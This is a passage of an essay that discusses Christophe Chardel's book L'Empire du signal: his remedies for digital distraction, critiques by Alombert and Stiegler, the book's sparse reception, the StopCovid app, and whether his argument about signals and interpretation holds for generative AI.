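Chardel's main remedy is to teach pupils to analyse images and data flows as they already learn to analyse texts. He calls this the art of commentary. He would also have them study stories about technology, such as the film *Her* and the series *Black Mirror*. He argues that citizenship requires the ability to interpret the images and information we receive, as well as the freedom to express ourselves.

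A pupil commenting on a poem might ask who is speaking, to whom, and why one line follows another. Similar questions work quite well on a news feed, such as who posted an item, what came just before it, and whether the number of likes changes how the pupil reads it. But a whole class can look at the same poem, while each pupil has a different feed that will have changed by tomorrow. Neither the pupils nor the teacher knows why the posts came in that order.

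Chardel's work with designers is useful here. His and Avenati's students made a data-tracking tool that gave a class something to look at together. He also hopes that making data traces visible will reduce the mystique of these machines, which in his view only produce and process information.

He also recommends solitude, which Hannah Arendt described as keeping ourselves company so that we can think, and distinguished from loneliness, in which other people have deserted us. Chardel says that nobody can dare to use their own understanding without some disconnection and silence, and that we should stop fearing the "vertigo of the void". Of all his remedies, this one most directly restores the breaks that permanent reachability takes away. But it is easier for some people, such as a professor who can close the office door, than for others, such as a courier who loses deliveries by switching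 off the app they work through.

Chardel thinks art can help because, as he told Ouishare, it "awakens without prescribing". Artists use devices in ways their makers did not intend, and he wants young engineers to learn from them that they can play with technology. The reviewer reports that the book gives a special place to manual art, which lets people shape material as they imagine it, and treats artistic practice as a condition of taking part in democratic life. That seems too strong, since plenty of people vote, organise and argue without making any art. It is more plausible that someone who has taken a camera apart to make something odd with it is less likely to think it could only ever have worked in one way.

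### Changing the reader or changing the tool

Most of these remedies require effort from users, and an obvious objection is that more thoughtful users would not change the platforms. Chardel tells Ouishare that screens seem to stun us with their light, and he admires the novelist René Barjavel for imagining, in the 1940s, people permanently absorbed in portable televisions. Alombert describes how companies produce this effect on purpose. Infinite scrolling removes the point where a person might stop, notifications exploit our alertness to anything new, and some apps use conditioning to build habits, so that people respond by reflex to the signals they receive. If so, readers who try to concentrate are working against teams of professionals employed to distract them.

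The same is true at work. Chardel and Reber themselves observe that most employees and managers accept the technology because resisting it would seem absurd. An employee who disconnects in the evening to be alone may have to explain it to their boss the next morning. A rule for everyone would help more, and since 2017 French law has required larger companies to negotiate with unions over a right to disconnect.

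Alombert wants to change digital tools, building on the idea of a "hermeneutic web" from Bernard Stiegler, the French philosopher of technology who also influenced Chardel. Its tools would leave room for people to interpret things and compare their interpretations, rather than relying only on an algorithm's statistics. Such a web does not exist yet, and she describes it as a set of principles for designers. She does not want governments to control content because she thinks this risks new forms of censorship.

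Stiegler's argument begins with the difference between a text and a television programme. Readers set their own pace and can go back to check whether an argument holds. They have also learned to write, so they can answer. Television viewers had to follow the programme at its speed, and most did not know how to make one.

Digital video could change this, and Stiegler's institute built a program called Ligne de temps ("timeline") to show how. It splits a film into shots, so that viewers can study the framing and editing much as they would the sentences of a text. They can attach notes to an exact moment, compare them with other people's notes on the same moment, and form groups around their disagreements. Alombert says that YouTube, by contrast, lets people comment on a video but not annotate it as it runs.

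Ligne de temps solves the problem that Chardel's commentary class has with a news feed, because it keeps everyone's material fixed. But annotating a video takes effort, and few people will want to do it in bed at night. A crowd looking for an enemy could also use annotations to attack someone as easily as it uses comments. Alombert knows that the tool isn't enough. She wants schools to teach people how to make videos so that they can watch them critically, and she wants platforms to stop depending on advertising and the capture of attention. A better annotation tool does not by itself give a company any reason to give up that business model.

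Chardel's work with designers answers part of the objection, because he gets future engineers to make things as well as criticise them. But his students' tool didn't change the companies' behaviour. It let users watch their data being exploited without giving them a way to stop it. For the course to go as far as Alombert, students would have to redesign the feed itself, for instance by giving it an end, and then work out who would pay for it.

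## How the book was received and what it implies for generative AI

The book found few reviewers, and academic journals and the national press seem to have largely passed over it. Libération consulted Chardel as an expert on digital writing, but that was not a review of the book. The only long, freely available review appears to be the one in Revue Politique et Parlementaire, so one reviewer has shaped much of what people without a copy can know about the book. With more reviewers, someone might have asked Chardel who would pay for a different kind of feed.

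### A review without objections

The reviewer calls the essay "dense et enrichissant" (dense and enriching), praises Chardel's erudition and particularly likes that he lets readers connect his text with many other authors. The reviewer makes one such connection by quoting Dominique Wolton, a French sociologist of communication, who thinks a moment always comes when people should switch off their machines and start talking. Wolton shares Chardel's impatience with speed but recommends conversation, while Chardel recommends written culture.

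The review doesn't criticise the book. The reviewer first asks whether a constant flow of information numbs our ability to analyse and interpret, then assumes that it does, without discussing how anyone could find out whether people interpret less than they used to. Between quotations the reviewer often uses Chardel's vocabulary, which makes it hard to tell reporting from agreement. The verdict is good evidence that a sympathetic reader enjoyed the book, but not that its argument is sound.

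The review is more useful on how far Chardel's pessimism goes. The reviewer concludes that he isn't condemning digital technology, which seems right. In a passage quoted in the review, Chardel grants that digital media have given people many more ways to express themselves and get information, and have helped to redefine public space. He objects that technology also arrives as a "brute fact", with consequences for working conditions and for how people treat one another.

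Few later works cite *L'Empire du signal*. Jenny's review of Carbone and Lingua's book on screens lists it in a bibliography of 44 works. Chardel himself has done more than anyone else to pursue its questions.

### StopCovid

In June 2020 the French government launched StopCovid, a contact-tracing app. As Loveluck (2020) explains in *L'application StopCovid*, each phone detected other users nearby and kept a history of them. Users who tested positive could report it in the app so that it could warn those contacts. Loveluck considered the app a risky way to fight the epidemic.

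Chardel and his colleague Charolles both objected to the StopCovid app. Charolles (2020) did so first, in May, in *StopCovid or when technology could surreptitiously replace humans and democracy*. TIB lists two texts by Chardel from that year, whose titles call the app "democratically fragile" and "problematic" ethically and politically. According to the VP-IP Chair's programme, Chardel and Charolles also worked on the question with the jurist Mireille Delmas-Marty of the Collège de France, and looked back on that work in December 2020 at a session on surveillance and freedoms in times of crisis.

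These titles are about politics, but the book's vocabulary also suggests an objection about accuracy. A phone registers closeness as a signal, which doesn't show whether two people sat on either side of a glass partition or sang in the same choir. A human contact tracer could find that out by asking them.

StopCovid is still harder for Chardel to criticize than facial recognition. People chose whether to install it, whether to report a positive test, and how to respond to a warning. Its signals can also record contacts that a patient couldn't name to a contact tracer, such as a stranger who sat next to them on a train.

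The app had little chance to do either good or harm. By the government's count, people downloaded it 2.8 million times between June 2 and October 21, 2020, in a country of about 67 million. Both people in an encounter needed the app for it to record the encounter, so if users were spread evenly through the population, it could have recorded fewer than one encounter in 500.

The government relaunched the StopCovid app as TousAntiCovid on October 22, and downloads of the new version reached 36.6 million. That figure is weak evidence of trust in contact tracing, because the app later stored the health certificates that people needed to enter restaurants. The certificate check is a much better example of what worries Chardel, because a waiter scanned a code and the result determined whether the customer could sit down.

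### How dark is the diagnosis?

In January 2025 Chardel spoke as author of *L'Empire du signal* in a seminar series on "computer totalitarianism" at the Fondation Maison des sciences de l'homme (FMSH), a Paris foundation for the social sciences. The organisers argue in their announcement, *The mirage of information* (FMSH, 2024), that the internet's promise of emancipation hides unprecedented centralisation and bureaucracy. They call artificial intelligence "as foolish as other machines" and say it masks questions of power and profit. The main danger, they argue, is that human intelligence may become mechanical and people may lose their inner life.

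The organisers wrote this description for the whole series, not for Chardel's talk in particular. He does share their last fear, and has written that machine criteria contaminate the way we write, speak and think. But totalitarianism leaves people almost no room to act, and Chardel, in his summary of the book, presents the art of reading as an antidote and insists that "il est encore temps" (there is still time) to intervene. As a teacher, he also wants engineering students to play with technology, so he can't believe that it is already too late to act.

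Chardel was more hopeful still in March 2024, at a colloquium at the Centre Pompidou in Paris. In his abstract for MICA's *Hyper-interprétation et savoirs à l'ère du digital* (2024), he says the problem lies in a dominant way of relating to the world, organised around permanent "cognitive zapping", as well as in technology. He complains that people see digital technologies too narrowly, as instruments of hyper-consumption. He wants them to treat digital environments as a field of possibilities that calls for interpretation, or even "hyper-interpretation". This brings him closer to Bauman's account of a consumer society.

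The organisers, Franck Cormerais and Chardel's former co-author Khatchatourov, used "hyper-interpretation" in a more technical sense, to mean research that combines published work and catalogues with newer instruments such as maps, clustering algorithms and language models. They wanted this research to couple understanding with explanation. Chardel's abstract doesn't go that far. If he accepted their programme, he would have to give up the strict version of his claim that no model can capture the human world.

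### Calculated text that someone has to interpret

Chardel had written about generative AI by then. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Avenati, Chardel and colleagues (2023) published *ChatGPT, Socrate et moi* ("ChatGPT, Socrates and me") in the Paris journal Esprit. Their co-authors were Elsa Godart, Éric Guichard and Mara Magda Maftei. The three-page piece is open only to subscribers.

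In *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (La Grande Conversation, 2026), Alombert says that philosophy begins with the question Socrates and Plato raised in the *Phaedrus* of how a new technical medium for knowledge affects the mind's capacities.

*L'Empire du signal* came out before most people had used a language model, and its argument is hard to apply to these systems. A model converts a text into numbers, calculates a probability for each word fragment that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each step triggers the next, as a signal does in Chardel's account, yet the result is often a paragraph that readers have to interpret and can't simply obey.

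Suppose a woman asks a model to help her write to her brother after their mother's funeral, and the draft includes the sentence "I know we both did our best." The model produced the draft by calculation, but she has to read it as a sign, working out whether the sentence is true and whether her brother will hear it as a reproach because he visited less often.

The book's argument applies much better to a station gate or a credit-scoring program than to generative AI. We can't infer from how a machine processes text that its users will stop interpreting, which weakens the link Chardel makes between automation and the loss of interpretation.

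Chardel's claim that people delegate reading and writing to machines looks stronger than it did in 2020, when the available examples were hashtags and search engines. A manager can now have a model turn three notes into a polite email, and the employee who receives it can have another model turn it back into three notes. Neither of them has read the email, so although it is made of sentences, it has become a signal between two machines.

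Language models also raise a problem for Chardel's claim that interpretation depends on the distance between an author and a reader. The woman with the draft has plenty to interpret, even though it has no author, or at least none who knew her mother. This favours Derrida's view that signs work in the absence of their source. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, similarly question the assumptions about authorship in debates over language models. They doubt that we need a distinction between appearance and reality to describe what happens when people use these systems. In their view, the usual complaint that a model only appears to write assumes an account of writing that philosophers have good reason to dispute.

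Ertzscheid (2026) remarks in *La fable et le mythe. L'IA et la fin des collectifs* that Anthropic's most powerful models can easily write without the letter *e*. Georges Perec did this for a whole novel, *La Disparition* (1969). His father died in the war in 1940, and the Nazis deported his mother to Auschwitz. In French the letter sounds much like *eux*, "them", and many readers take the missing *e* to stand for his parents. A model could write such a text just as skilfully, and a reader could find it moving, but the missing letter would not stand for anyone the model had lost. If Chardel wants to say what written culture offers that generated text does not, this difference is a more promising place to start than the claim that machines can only handle codes.

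The same example weakens an argument by Victor Chaix, one of the speakers at the Centre Pompidou. He argued in MICA's programme that systems such as ChatGPT only rearrange what people have already said according to its probability, whereas interpretation departs from what is probable. But *e* is the most common letter in French, so a model that avoids it must repeatedly pass over the most likely word, and is quite capable of producing improbable text. Chaix could still reply that someone gave the model the rule, and that Perec had a reason for choosing his.

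### Suspicious readers

Generated text may even make people interpret more. At the same colloquium, Sophie Pènes suggested that AI-generated images lead viewers to look closely at an image's form, ask what has gone into it and check its sources. She thought people might come to look at images in general this way. Chardel wants schools to teach something very similar.

Readers have become suspicious of books as well. Gabaret (2026), in *C'était ça ou ne pas créer ?*, discusses Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir*, which drew striking media attention because he was suspected of using generative AI. His supporters at first saw the affair as a symbol of racist hostility. Gabaret points out that critics had challenged the idea of the author as sole master of a work long before such tools existed. The dispute involved a lot of interpretation, but much of it concerned where the sentences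 came from rather than what they meant.

Suspicion can also become a reflex. A reader who closes a book after spotting a phrase that chatbots often use has reacted to a signal, and may have misjudged a human writer. Pènes's hope depends on viewers asking further questions once they have guessed that a machine was involved.

Guichard, who wrote the Esprit piece with four others, drew a conclusion more awkward for Chardel in his abstract for MICA's colloquium. He argues that writing shapes how people interpret and also makes it possible to mechanise interpretation. Language models support this, since companies could train them only because people had already written so much down. Chardel wants written culture to protect us from these machines, but it supplied the material for them. Guichard worries about ownership. He says that multinational companies have confiscated digital writing, and that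 people who know how to write need to found a stable written culture that others can share. That would take a political project, which careful reading cannot replace.

### When the answer arrives too early

Samira Ouardi, a researcher and local-government official, takes a different view in *Habiter le tiers sociotechnique*, published in the French magazine AOC. Ouardi (2026) argues that a language model is a "sociotechnical third party", rather than a subject or a neutral tool, because it intervenes as people form their questions and work out their reasoning. Its responses to what someone types change what that person thinks next, and over time it can become the milieu in which people think.

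Ouardi worries less about a model's errors than about losing the detours, slowness and dead ends through which people learn. A student writing about Sophocles' *Antigone* might begin by assuming that Antigone is right, get stuck because King Creon has a case too, and go back to the beginning of the play. A model could have given her both positions in a few seconds. Even if she had then interpreted its answer well, comparing it carefully with the text and finding a mistake, she would not have had to get stuck and start again.

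This is a problem for Chardel's remedy, the art of commentary, which starts with a text already in front of the reader. Commentary can teach the student to question what the model has produced, but it helps her much less in the half hour before she asks. Chardel's defence of solitude and silence is more useful here, because they give her time when no answer is available.

Ouardi does not treat the change as wholly new, since writing, the printed book and the page also changed how people think. She wants people to keep several milieux for thinking, and the possibility of getting lost in them, but she doesn't propose giving up language models. Her version is easier to act on than Chardel's "from writing to screens". For example, the student could spend the first hour with the play and a pencil, then argue about Creon with a friend, and only then open the model.

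How much a student would lose by using an AI model before working on a play alone is an empirical question. Getting stuck sometimes teaches people a lot and sometimes only makes them give up. A student with no one to ask may learn more from answering questions generated by a model than from another evening alone with the play.
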